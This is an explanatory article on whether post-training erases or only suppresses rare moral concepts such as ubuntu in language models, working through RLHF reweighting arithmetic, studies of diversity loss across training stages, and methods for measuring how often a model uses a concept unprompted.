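# Whether post-training deletes rare moral concepts from a language model or only stops it using them by default

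## What it means to lose a moral concept or to leave it unused

Post-training is a second round of training that turns a language model, which predicts text, into an assistant by shaping how it answers people. When these assistants give advice about money, family and work, they use some moral ideas far more often than others. If an idea that many people live by never appears, post-training is an obvious possible cause. It may have erased the idea, or it may have left the idea in place but made the model use others by default, in which case a user who asks for the idea will still get it. It is also possible that the model never learned the idea in the first place. An ordinary conversation does not show which of these has happened, and each needs a different repair.

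In an invented but ordinary case, a well-paid man in Durban asks a chat model whether he should keep paying a cousin's school fees, even though this is delaying his purchase of a house. The answer covers healthy boundaries, a realistic monthly budget and a kind way to tell relatives about limits. It does not use the idea of ubuntu, the southern African view that a person is a person through other people.

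South Africans call payments like these "black tax" and disagree about them. IOL's *Master’s degree graduate weighs in on some “black tax” misconceptions* lists school fees for younger siblings among the usual duties and describes a graduate who asked students whether they felt the duty as a burden or as an act of ubuntu. Malilimalo Phaswana, whose doctoral thesis the University of Cape Town presented in *‘Black Tax’* (2025), found that many participants saw no burden and measured success by how far the whole family rose. Some South African advice also favours setting boundaries. The lifestyle site W24 (2019), which mentions "ubuntu tax" as another name for the expectation, passes on one woman's advice to learn to say no. So the chat model's answer may be right for this man, but its defect is that it omits a consideration many people in his place would weigh first.

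Real chat models leave similar gaps. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot what separates the "developed world" from the "underdeveloped world". None of the four answers mentioned ubuntu economics, Frantz Fanon or Samir Amin. McKenna and Tshuma write that models can produce text about African thinkers on request, which would mean that the models learned the material, but they also suggest that the training data contains too little of this tradition for it to appear in answers. The study was small and exploratory, and it tested only finished products, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

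### From base model to chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that store what it learns, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. In symbols, pretraining minimizes −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The result is the base model, which continues documents. If someone types in the Durban man's question, it might write a reply or continue with two more readers' letters from the same advice column.

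Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to reproduce example answers. The next stage is preference tuning, in which people, or a reward model that imitates their judgements, compare candidate answers, and training moves the model towards the preferred ones. Well-known methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Preference tuning tends to make rare framings even rarer. The result of post-training is the chat model that people use.

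Post-training optimises a model to answer questions and no longer to continue documents. This change is strong enough that Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) had to account for it in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* when they tested what models remember from Wikipedia. They presented each passage once as unfinished text and once with a question at the end. Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, so it could in principle erase a concept.

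### What ubuntu asks of the man in Durban

*Ubuntu* is a word from the Nguni languages that literally means "humanness". The maxim associated with it is *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". Other languages of the region have words for the same quality, such as *hunhu* in Shona and *botho* in Sesotho, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hunhu/Ubuntu in the Traditional Thought of Southern Africa*.

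Thaddeus Metz (2019), in *The African Ethic of Ubuntu*, describes ubuntu as the ideal of a life that prizes communal relationships. Such a relationship has two parts. People identify with one another when they think of themselves as a "we", take pride or feel shame in what the others do, and pursue projects together. They show solidarity when they help one another for the other's sake. Metz gives ubuntu most of the credit for South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which dealt with apartheid-era crimes without retribution, and the country's Constitutional Court appealed to it in ruling against the death penalty.

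The most relevant contrast for the cousin's school fees comes from a longer chapter by Metz in *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (Ukpokolo, ed., 2017). Metz argues that people in the West tend to see giving to someone who has no right to the money as generosity, while more Africans see it as a duty that grows with what the giver can spare and what the other person needs. Metz quotes a saying that if the first of a person's two cows gives enough milk for the household, then under ubuntu, the owner should donate the milk of the second. An answer that reasoned from ubuntu would have to consider whether the household needs the money for the house deposit or can spare it, and could still favour smaller payments.

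Scholars do not agree on what ubuntu is. Metz compares six readings, which ground right action in human dignity, in welfare, in welfare limited by rights, in self-realisation, in solidarity with threatened groups, or in harmony. Metz tests them against twelve moral judgements, half of which are, in Metz's view, more common among Africans than among Westerners, and finds that harmony, meaning shared identity plus good will, fits best. Futter, in *Ethical Methodology in Metz’s Theory of Ubuntu*, objects that this procedure distorts ubuntu if the word names a virtue. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Onyebuchi Eze thinks that many writers romanticise the precolonial past and wrongly rank the community above the individual. Anyone who scores model answers has to allow for these disputes, or a good answer based on Eze's reading will lose marks for differing from Metz's.

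### Having the concept and having the word

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes an ongoing dispute over whether language models have concepts in the human sense. We can tell a lost concept from an unused one without settling that dispute, because the distinction depends only on abilities that show in behaviour. For this purpose, a model has a moral concept if it can apply the concept to new cases, distinguish it from similar concepts and work out what follows from it.

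In a new case, where the cousin fails a year and hides it, a model with the concept would discuss how the family can mend the breach before discussing whether the cousin has forfeited the money. The concept also has consequences for what the man should do. Ubuntu gives weight to agreement, which suggests that he should work the question out with his relatives, whereas the original answer has him announce a limit to them.

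Ideas close to ubuntu are harder to tell apart from it, and Metz's chapter in Ukpokolo's volume has good test cases. Members of the party that enforced apartheid had a strong shared identity, but nobody would call that ubuntu. Two strangers in separate rooms who press buttons that bring each other meals show good will, but they don't share an identity. So "pay, because blood is thicker than water" expresses family loyalty rather than ubuntu, and "pay, because the money does more good in a school than in a house" is a calculation of welfare. Stereotypes can also be mistaken for ubuntu. In the stories that McKenna and Tshuma collected, family sacrifice motivated the characters with Black African names. The two researchers see this as an individualist's picture of African life, not as ubuntu.

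Asking a model to define a concept is quick but gives only weak evidence that the model has the concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why. It calls a set of questions a "keystone" if any person who answers all of them correctly must also know how to sort instances of the concept from non-instances. Exams work on people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways, so they work on a model only if its possible misunderstandings are the same as people's.

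One experiment suggests that models can define a concept correctly and still fail to use it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use a concept they had just defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at both producing and editing examples. In classification, they got a little over a quarter of the answers wrong, for a score of 0.55 on a scale where random guessing would score 1. These models are old and none of the concepts was moral, so the percentages do not carry over to a moral concept such as ubuntu in a current system. The gap between defining and using is still reason enough to test use directly.

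People can also use the word without the concept, or the concept without the word. An article in Personal Finance (2026) names ubuntu as the basis of family obligation, then treats that obligation as a source of guilt and harmful money habits. The participants in Phaswana's research could describe success as something a family achieves together without using the word. A model can do either. It might write "In the spirit of ubuntu, set firm limits", which uses the word as decoration, or "Your cousin's schooling is partly your own project, so sit down with the family and see who can carry which term", which applies the concept without naming it. A search for the string "ubuntu" would wrongly count the first answer as using the concept and miss the second.

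### Five states a concept can be in

A concept is in default use when the model applies it fairly often to prompts, such as the Durban question, that name neither the concept nor a perspective. A single answer is weak evidence of default use, because a chat model samples its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently the next time. Better evidence is how often the concept appears across many answers to many such questions.

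If the concept is rare or absent by default but appears when the prompt calls for it, the state is default suppression. For example, the man might add that he wants the matter considered as his grandmother in KwaMashu would consider it, and the answer might then treat the fees as a shared undertaking. "Suppression" here describes a pattern in the output, whatever its cause. A base model can neglect a concept too, so there is reason to suspect post-training only if the base model uses the concept more than the chat model does. Sampling settings can also be responsible. As *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains, common settings cut off the least probable continuations before the model picks one, and a rare idea may be among them.

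Access loss is the state in which prompting no longer brings the concept out, although the weights still hold it. The failure has to survive a serious range of prompts, since the next wording might have worked. What then separates access loss from deletion is brief retraining on a small set of examples. If the concept returns quickly, and returns in cases that the examples did not cover, it was still there. (Latent retention is the general term for a concept that the weights still hold, whether or not it shows.)

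Deletion means that the concept is gone, so the model relearns it no faster than a model that never had it. Judging whether relearning is slow or fast therefore requires a suitable comparison model.

Relearning speed can't distinguish a model that lost a concept from one that never had it, because both must learn it from scratch. Telling them apart requires testing the base model. If the base model could apply ubuntu and the chat model must relearn it from scratch, post-training deleted the concept. If the base model could not apply it either, even with prompting and retraining, there was nothing to delete. When a developer keeps the base model private, outsiders can test only the chat model, so they cannot tell which happened.

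The closest published parallel concerns facts. Calderon and colleagues sort each fact by whether a model has encoded it and whether the model can recall it, directly or only after intermediate reasoning. They deliberately set a lower bar for encoding a fact than for knowing it. A fact counts as encoded if most of the model's gradable answers are right in at least one training-like context, and as known only if most are right for every question in a set with different wordings and directions. Moral concepts call for the same asymmetry. If one prompt reliably produces ubuntu reasoning without spelling that reasoning out, it rules out both that the concept was deleted and that the model never learned it, but no single failure can establish either.

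If post-training only stopped the model from using the concept by default, the man in Durban can get the missing consideration back by adding one sentence to his prompt, but no sentence will bring it back if the concept was deleted. Even if the concept is still there, he has to know to write that sentence, and people who lack shared words for what they live through, a wrong that philosophers call hermeneutical injustice, may not.

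### Why the model may never have learned it

A rare moral concept here is one that seldom appears in the training text, however many people hold it. Ubuntu is a plausible example, since Metz writes that the ethic is several hundred years old but the written scholarship on it is new. Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, expected mainly Western-centred reasoning from models because their training data contains so little from African traditions. That claim about the training data is a reasonable guess, but it isn't based on a count.

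In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. As the number of such documents rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% to above 55%. To check that frequency was the cause, they deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, removing about 30% of the collection, and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had had few, since the original model was already doing badly on them.

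Their study found that, for facts that appeared in very few documents, counting pages that mentioned only the subject or only the answer did not predict accuracy at all. Counting the word "ubuntu" could mislead in the same way, because it is also the name of a popular operating system and a raw count would include a great many pages about software.

Badhe and colleagues review the likely mechanisms. A fact's expected effect on the weights is proportional to its share of the training text, so a fact that is a thousand times rarer has about a thousandth of the effect, and updates from more common material can overwrite it. Tokenisers, which cut text into pieces before training, also tend to split words from less-resourced languages into many fragments. This problem would probably affect the Zulu maxim more than its English translation.

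It is less clear now than in 2022 how far the worry applies to large models. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that models might need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on the rarest questions. Calderon and colleagues now find that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 Wikipedia facts in their test, yet fail to recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. The gap between popular and obscure facts is a few percentage points in encoding but often more than 25 in recall. Some of the failures in the older results probably came from failed recall rather than missing knowledge, and a plain quiz cannot distinguish the two.

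A model may still never have learned a rare moral concept, for two reasons. First, the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, and a moral idea that people pass on mainly in speech lacks that advantage. Second, a concept is not a fact, and *CoLoTa* (2025) points out that the earlier frequency studies tested memory for facts but not reasoning with rare knowledge. This difference could make a concept easier or harder to learn than a fact. A model might assemble something close to ubuntu from plentiful writing about kinship and fellowship, or that writing might lead it to treat ubuntu as nothing more than charity and family loyalty. A large recent model has very likely encountered ubuntu in training, because the concept appears in encyclopedia entries and court rulings. For a small model, or for a concept with a thinner written record, whether the base model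 can use the concept is an open question.

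## How post-training makes a rare moral framing rarer

Suppose that a base model can reason from ubuntu and does so in 2% of its answers to the man in Durban. Preference tuning can cut that share to 0.1%, or even 0.005%, if the training signal scores ubuntu answers slightly below answers about budgets and boundaries. This can happen even if nobody decided that ubuntu is a bad way to think about school fees. A short formula gives the size of the drop and shows why we can't tell from the drop alone whether the model will still use ubuntu when the man asks for it.

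### The reweighting formula

RLHF has two aims that conflict. Training should raise the reward, which is the score that the reward model gives to an answer. It should also keep the chat model near the model it started from, because unrestrained training for a high score ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the two aims as one quantity to maximise:

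E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer sampled from the model π, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the base model. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) over answers sampled from π, and it is zero only if both models give every answer the same probability. The factor 1/β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model.

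For a single prompt, the best π has an exact form. Both terms are averages over π's answers, so they merge into one:

−(1/β) · E[log( π(y | x) / (π_base(y | x) · exp(βr(x, y))) )]

Apart from a constant, this is −1/β times the KL divergence between π and a reweighted copy of the base model. A KL divergence can't go below zero, and it reaches zero when the two distributions are equal, so the best π is the reweighted copy itself:

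π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

Training multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(βr), then divides by Z(x), the sum of all these products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same solution, but it fits the model directly to the preference data, without a separate reward model.

In the formula above, β is the inverse of the penalty strength, so a large β means a weak penalty and a strong push towards high reward. Many papers instead use β for the penalty strength itself and write exp(r/β), so a small β means a weak penalty. The mathematics is the same, but the effect of raising or lowering β is reversed.

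### From 2% to almost nothing

If every answer to the Durban question that reasons from ubuntu gets Δ less reward than every answer that doesn't, then under the formula the odds of an ubuntu answer shrink by a factor of exp(βΔ).

The base model's odds of using the ubuntu framing are 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. If βΔ is 3, post-training divides those odds by about 20, to about 0.001, and the framing appears in roughly 0.1% of answers. If βΔ is 6, it divides them by about 403, and the framing appears in roughly 0.005% of answers. Someone who read a few hundred answers would probably not see the framing in either case.

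Suppose the man mentions ubuntu in his question, and this raises the base model's share of ubuntu answers to 90%. The chat model's share then depends on how much the reward penalises those answers. If the penalty is the same as before, the odds of 9 to 1 shrink by the same factors, and the share drops to about 31% or 2%. But raters may well mark an answer up for doing what the user asked. If that removes the penalty, the share stays at 90%.

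| Prompt and reward | Base model | Chat model, default βΔ = 3 | Chat model, default βΔ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu not named | 2% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Ubuntu named, same penalty | 90% | 31% | 2% |
| Ubuntu named, no penalty | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A chat model that uses ubuntu in 0.005% of its default answers might use it nine times out of ten on request, or almost never. Telling which requires knowing the reward gap on prompts that name ubuntu, which can't be inferred from default answers.

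The formula assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training that makes ubuntu less likely on ordinary questions can also make it less likely on questions that ask for it. Dierking and colleagues saw prompted use fall when they deliberately trained models towards one side of a value disagreement. Real training can also narrow the output more than the formula predicts. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when the model cannot reach the ideal solution, a weak penalty can drive it towards a handful of answers, even though the penalty is meant to preserve the base model's variety. But developers often stop training before it reaches the optimum, which leaves more of the rare framing in place.

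### Where small reward gaps come from

A modest majority among raters is enough to produce a βΔ of 3. Developers usually pool all raters' choices and fit a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the share p of raters who prefer one answer over another into a reward gap of log(p / (1 − p)). If 57 raters in 100 prefer the answer about boundaries and 43 prefer the ubuntu answer, the gap is log(57/43), or about 0.28. Penalty strengths usually run from 0.01 to 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). At a strength of 0.1, the gap of 0.28 becomes a βΔ of 2.8, and a 65 to 35 split gives 6.2. At 0.01, a split of 51 to 49 already gives 4. A framing that 43% of raters prefer can therefore end up in about one answer in a thousand.

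Slocum and colleagues calculate that if 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other, and the model starts out indifferent between them, a penalty of 0.1 leads the model to give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this effect in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They point out that with no penalty, a 51 to 49 majority is enough to make the model give only the majority's answer. A penalty softens this but introduces a different bias, because it ties the result to a base model that wasn't built to represent people's preferences. At a penalty strength of 1, for example, raters who favoured the ubuntu answer by 70 to 30 would raise its share from 2% to only about 4.5%. Xiao and colleagues show that this bias remains even when the reward model captures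 people's preferences perfectly.

At the weaker penalties that developers actually use, the raters matter much more than the base model. With a penalty of 0.1, a 60 to 40 majority in favour of ubuntu would lift it from 2% of answers to just over half. A framing that is rare in the training text can thus become common if enough raters prefer it, and the formula makes it rarer only when most of them prefer something else. They probably will if the pool includes few people who live by ubuntu.

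Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the bias. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, as do Slocum and colleagues. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure comes from maximising average reward and that the penalty only limits it. The 51 to 49 case supports the second view, since collapse is total exactly when there is no penalty. Still, the KL penalty protects minority views poorly. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting it into one term that keeps the model near its starting point and another that rewards variety, so that developers can increase variety separately. Xiao and colleagues also reward variety, and in tests on two small models their method brought the output 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did.

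Amplifying the majority is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error, which a majority vote helps remove. But a pooled dataset records a preference for the ubuntu answer in the same way whether the rater believes families ought to behave that way or clicked the wrong button.

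### Raters' liking for typical text

Reward gaps can also arise when no rater has a view on the moral question. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people prefer text that feels familiar and reads easily, and that this "typicality bias" gets into the reward. It models the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α · log π_base(y | x), so an answer scores higher if the base model gives it a higher probability. The paper tests this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate both correctness and overall helpfulness, using only pairs with equal correctness ratings. Raters still tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Some of this preference may be a fair reward for clear writing, since equally correct answers can still differ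 in quality.

Putting this reward into the reweighting formula raises each base probability to the power 1 + α/(penalty strength). Any positive α therefore makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer, even among answers of equal merit. If α happened to equal the penalty strength, the power would be 2, and an ubuntu framing would fall from 2% to about 0.04%, treating each framing as a single answer for simplicity. (The measured values of α can't go straight into this sum, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to log-probabilities per token and not per answer.)

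Typicality bias and a majority's dislike of ubuntu also have different implications for prompted use. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a typical answer is one that is probable given the prompt. Once the man names ubuntu, an ubuntu answer is the typical one, and squaring the odds raises its probability from 90% to about 99%. On this account, typicality bias would make ubuntu answers rarer by default but more common when the user asks for one. It is less certain that human raters judge this way, since someone who has never met the idea may find an ubuntu answer strange even when the user has asked for it.

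If the bias favours the most typical reply to each prompt, a different kind of prompt should get around it. Zhang and colleagues use a method called verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. The bias pushes a model asked for one joke towards the most typical joke, but even the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes contains a variety of them. They tested the method on Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model with a published checkpoint for each training stage, by having it continue poems and scoring how much the continuations differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. Under ordinary prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Under verbalized sampling, the final score was about 30%, two thirds of the base model's. Much of the variety had evidently survived in the weights. This fits the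 superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and that post-training mainly selects a style of answer.

In verbalized sampling, asking for many answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers the model could give. On simple questions with a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling. Asking for many answers is probably what helps someone looking for a missing moral framing.

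Neither set of experiments tested moral advice. The closest was a simulated conversation in which one side asks the other to give to a children's charity. Verbalized sampling brought the simulated donations closer to what real people gave. Even fully restoring the base model's variety would not help the man in Durban much. If 2% of base answers use ubuntu, there is only about a 10% chance that any of five independent answers will use it. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking only for answers below a stated probability, which is better suited to finding something rare, and variety rose as they lowered the limit.

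### Which stage does the narrowing

The reweighting formula covers preference tuning, but a chat model has usually been through SFT first. SFT has no penalty for moving away from the base model, so if none of the example answers use ubuntu reasoning, nothing in the objective preserves its 2% share. Preference tuning normally starts from the SFT model, so the losses compound. If SFT cut the share to 0.5%, a βΔ of 3 would reduce it to about 0.025%.

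Experiments suggest that SFT often causes most of the loss in output diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through its published checkpoints. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the Think lineage, which reasons in writing before it answers, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity, DPO removed 4% and the final round of reinforcement learning restored 4%. In the Instruct lineage, which answers directly, SFT removed 38% of the base model's diversity, DPO 23% and reinforcement learning 5%. Both lineages finished with a little over a third of the base model's diversity.

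Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at SFT to the training data. Two teacher models wrote the examples for Think, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model that had already been through SFT. The 38% is therefore the loss that remained after Instruct's broader data had reversed part of the loss from Think's SFT.

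A third lineage skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, yet it kept 93% of the base model's diversity, so removing the penalty does not always cause collapse. One likely reason is that many of the rewards checked whether an answer was correct or followed the instructions. Many different answers can pass such a check, but there is no such check for moral advice. The variety also came with lower accuracy, as these models scored 50% to 61% on a school mathematics test where Think scored 93%.

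On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested values, Think lost 78% of its diversity. This is the closest the study comes to the Durban question, but the score measures how much answers vary, not which views they express. It could stay high after ubuntu disappeared, or fall while ubuntu remained. Some of the loss is also welcome. On one coding test, less than a tenth of the drop came from correct programs becoming more alike, and the rest came from wrong programs disappearing. Nobody can separate the loss this way for moral advice, because questions about family obligations have no answer key.

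Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how people use a finished model can't fix the loss of variety on its own. Their evidence is that switching off Think's written reasoning brought no variety back. This test is narrow, and the poems from Tulu 3 suggest that a different request can bring back a good deal of it.

Diversity scores don't measure the direction in which a model's values move. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured it by putting 550 questions on 11 contested topics to four Llama and Qwen models at many points during training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. SFT shifted the models' values early and substantially. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of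 it in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive when trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions. Neither dataset's makers had set out to teach a view on immigration, but the shifts matched the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

Preference tuning on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, then changed little, although support on climate change still rose by 0.20 under one tuning method and 0.27 under another. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style and length and hardly at all in values, so the model can learn little about values from them. To test a clear signal, they wrote opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and always marked the same side as preferred. DPO then raised support on immigration by 0.53 when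 the SFT model already leaned that way, but moved it only part of the way in the other direction. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method in RLHF, barely moved it.

The majority formula assumes that the preference data contain a reward gap against ubuntu, but common datasets may contain only a faint one. The formula also predicts that a weaker penalty allows larger shifts. This held under PPO, but Bhatia and colleagues report the reverse for DPO. In their models, a missing moral framing more probably comes from the example answers in SFT. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in a much larger system. It traces most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour to pretraining and SFT rather than later reinforcement learning, though its researchers warn against assuming the same of other models.

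### When fine-tuning restores variety

SFT does not have to make a model's answers less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They prove that the difference between the model's match rate and the human rate can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that learns the human distribution well must therefore be about as varied as people are. A model trained on too little data can be either less varied than people or more varied.

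They then trained four small chat models on answers to three large social surveys. Before training, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After about 3,000 examples, the typical rate was within 10% of the human rate for every model and survey. With smaller datasets, the rate could rise first. One model that started near the human rate on the US General Social Survey reached 2.2 times that rate before falling back.

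This is compatible with the heavy losses in Olmo 3, because SFT pulls a model towards whatever its examples contain, and examples from two teacher models are less varied than examples from thousands of survey respondents. Developers who wanted to keep ubuntu in default use could include answers that reason from it, in roughly the proportion they wanted to see. Skobelev and colleagues do not extend this remedy to preference tuning, where the objective itself pulls the model towards the majority, however much data there is.

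The survey result is also limited evidence about rare views. The prompts named the respondent's demographic group, so they did not test which views the model expresses by default. And the matching rate depends mainly on the common answers. If 2% of people hold a view and the model never expresses it, the matching rate rises by only about 4%, well within the 10% that counts as close to human.

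## Measuring how often the concept appears unprompted

The tester first measures default use by asking the chat model many questions to which the concept is relevant, without naming it, and counting the answers that apply it. Outsiders can run this test because it needs only ordinary access to the finished model. A low count shows that the model rarely applies the concept unprompted, but later tests have to establish why.

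### Writing questions that don't give the concept away

Each dilemma should include the facts that make the concept relevant, without anyone's moral opinion of them. For the man in Durban, the facts are the cousin's school fees, a mother who can't pay them, his salary and the delay to his house. The prompt does not mention ubuntu, "black tax", the city or what his grandmother would think.

Published dilemmas often break this rule. In 2024, Tlaie gave models seven dilemmas drawn from several traditions. In the one Tlaie connects with ubuntu, a villager can study abroad, but a local project that many people rely on would suffer. The situation suits the concept, but one of the questions asks for a compromise that honours "the interconnectedness of people", so a model that talks about interconnectedness may only be repeating the question.

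*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) uses a dilemma even closer to the Durban case. An eldest child has a job offer in another country, and the ageing parents need regular support. The prompt adds that the community considers it the eldest's duty to stay. The answer therefore shows how much weight the model gives a duty the user has already raised. The tester has to cut the sentence about duty to find out whether the model would raise it unprompted.

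Naming a country is also a hint. Jeripity Venkata tested ten dilemmas in English, with and without the sentence "I am from Nigeria", and had AI judges score each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The sentence lowered the average from 4.17 to about 3.78. Language can be a hint too, though not always in the expected direction. With the country named in both versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave more collectivist advice in the country's own language than in English, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more individualist advice. A Zulu version of the test is worth running, but its results should be kept separate from the English ones.

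The dilemmas also need to cover a range of topics. Ubuntu bears on how a village treats a returning thief and on whom an employer lays off, so a test with only dilemmas about family money would miss much of it. A few questions where ubuntu is irrelevant, such as which phone contract to buy, would show whether a model brings up the idea regardless of the topic.

### How many answers are enough

The tester should sample answers at the settings users get. Jeripity Venkata set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked its most probable next token. That makes a study easier to repeat, but it hides rare framings because repeated answers are nearly identical.

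If the model uses the concept in a share p of its answers, the chance that n independent answers contain no use at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that a count of zero still allows, at the usual 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the concept appears in none of 500 answers, its true rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.6%. The table applies the same arithmetic to the invented rates from the reweighting example, where the base model used ubuntu in 2% of its answers and preference tuning cut that to 0.1% or 0.005%.

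| True rate | Chance of no use in 500 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance of at least one use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004% | about 150 |
| 0.1% | 61% | about 3,000 |
| 0.005% | 98% | about 60,000 |

If ubuntu appeared in none of 500 answers, that would be strong evidence that it appears less than 2% of the time, but the result would hardly help distinguish mild suppression from severe suppression.

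The formula assumes independent answers, but fifty answers to the same dilemma are not independent. In Jeripity Venkata's data, differences between dilemmas account for about 27% of the variation in scores. If use of ubuntu clustered to the same degree, 500 answers spread over ten dilemmas would carry about as much information as 35 independent ones, and a count of zero would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 8%. With two answers to each of 250 dilemmas, that limit would be under 0.8%, so it is better to write more dilemmas than to resample a few. These figures are only a guide, because a rare yes-or-no outcome may cluster differently from a five-point score.

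### Who should score the answers

Judges who know the concept should score whether each answer applies it, regardless of the answer's wording. They should also record whether the concept affects the advice or merely appears in it.

AI judges are cheaper than human judges but can be poor substitutes. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities rated AI-made stories about their own cultures. For the amaXhosa, whose language is closely related to Zulu, the scores of four AI judges correlated with the community's at only 0.26 to 0.33. Human raters also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Hausa raters reached 0.81 but Xichangana raters only 0.33, so a test needs several human judges and a check of their agreement.

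A written standard helps AI judges label answers as people do. In *The Culture Within* (2026), people and two AI judges were given the same cultural norm and labelled whether answers fitted it. Each AI judge matched about 86% of the human labels, but the AI judges were stricter, accepting about 49% of answers compared with 59% for people.

When a concept is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false detections than real ones. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and an AI judge wrongly flags 1% of the other answers. In 1,000 answers, about one will use the concept and the judge will wrongly flag about ten others. An AI judge can still sort the answers first if people then read everything it flags and a sample of the rest.

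The scoring categories can also hide the concept. Tlaie had two language models sort answers into eight schools of ethics, and ubuntu is not among the schools that the paper names. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) acknowledges that all five of its ethical frameworks come from Western philosophy and that communal ethics is missing. With categories like these, an answer that reasons from ubuntu has to be counted as something else, perhaps virtue ethics, so the final count shows no ubuntu even when the model used it.

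### What to compare the count with

A count of zero is hard to interpret without a rate to compare it with. Comparing it with the base model's rate on the same dilemmas helps show whether post-training caused the absence. It can also be compared with how often people who hold the concept would raise it. If 40 in 100 such people would mention the family's shared stake in the cousin's schooling, a chat model that never mentions it in 500 answers is leaving out something they care about. If only 3 in 1,000 would, a model that mentioned it at the same rate would still have more than a 20% chance of never mentioning it in 500 answers.

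In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compare the values models mention with a human baseline. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and sampled as many model judgements for each dilemma as there were human ones. They sorted the values in the stated reasons into 60 groups. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of the human mentions. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the human mentions.

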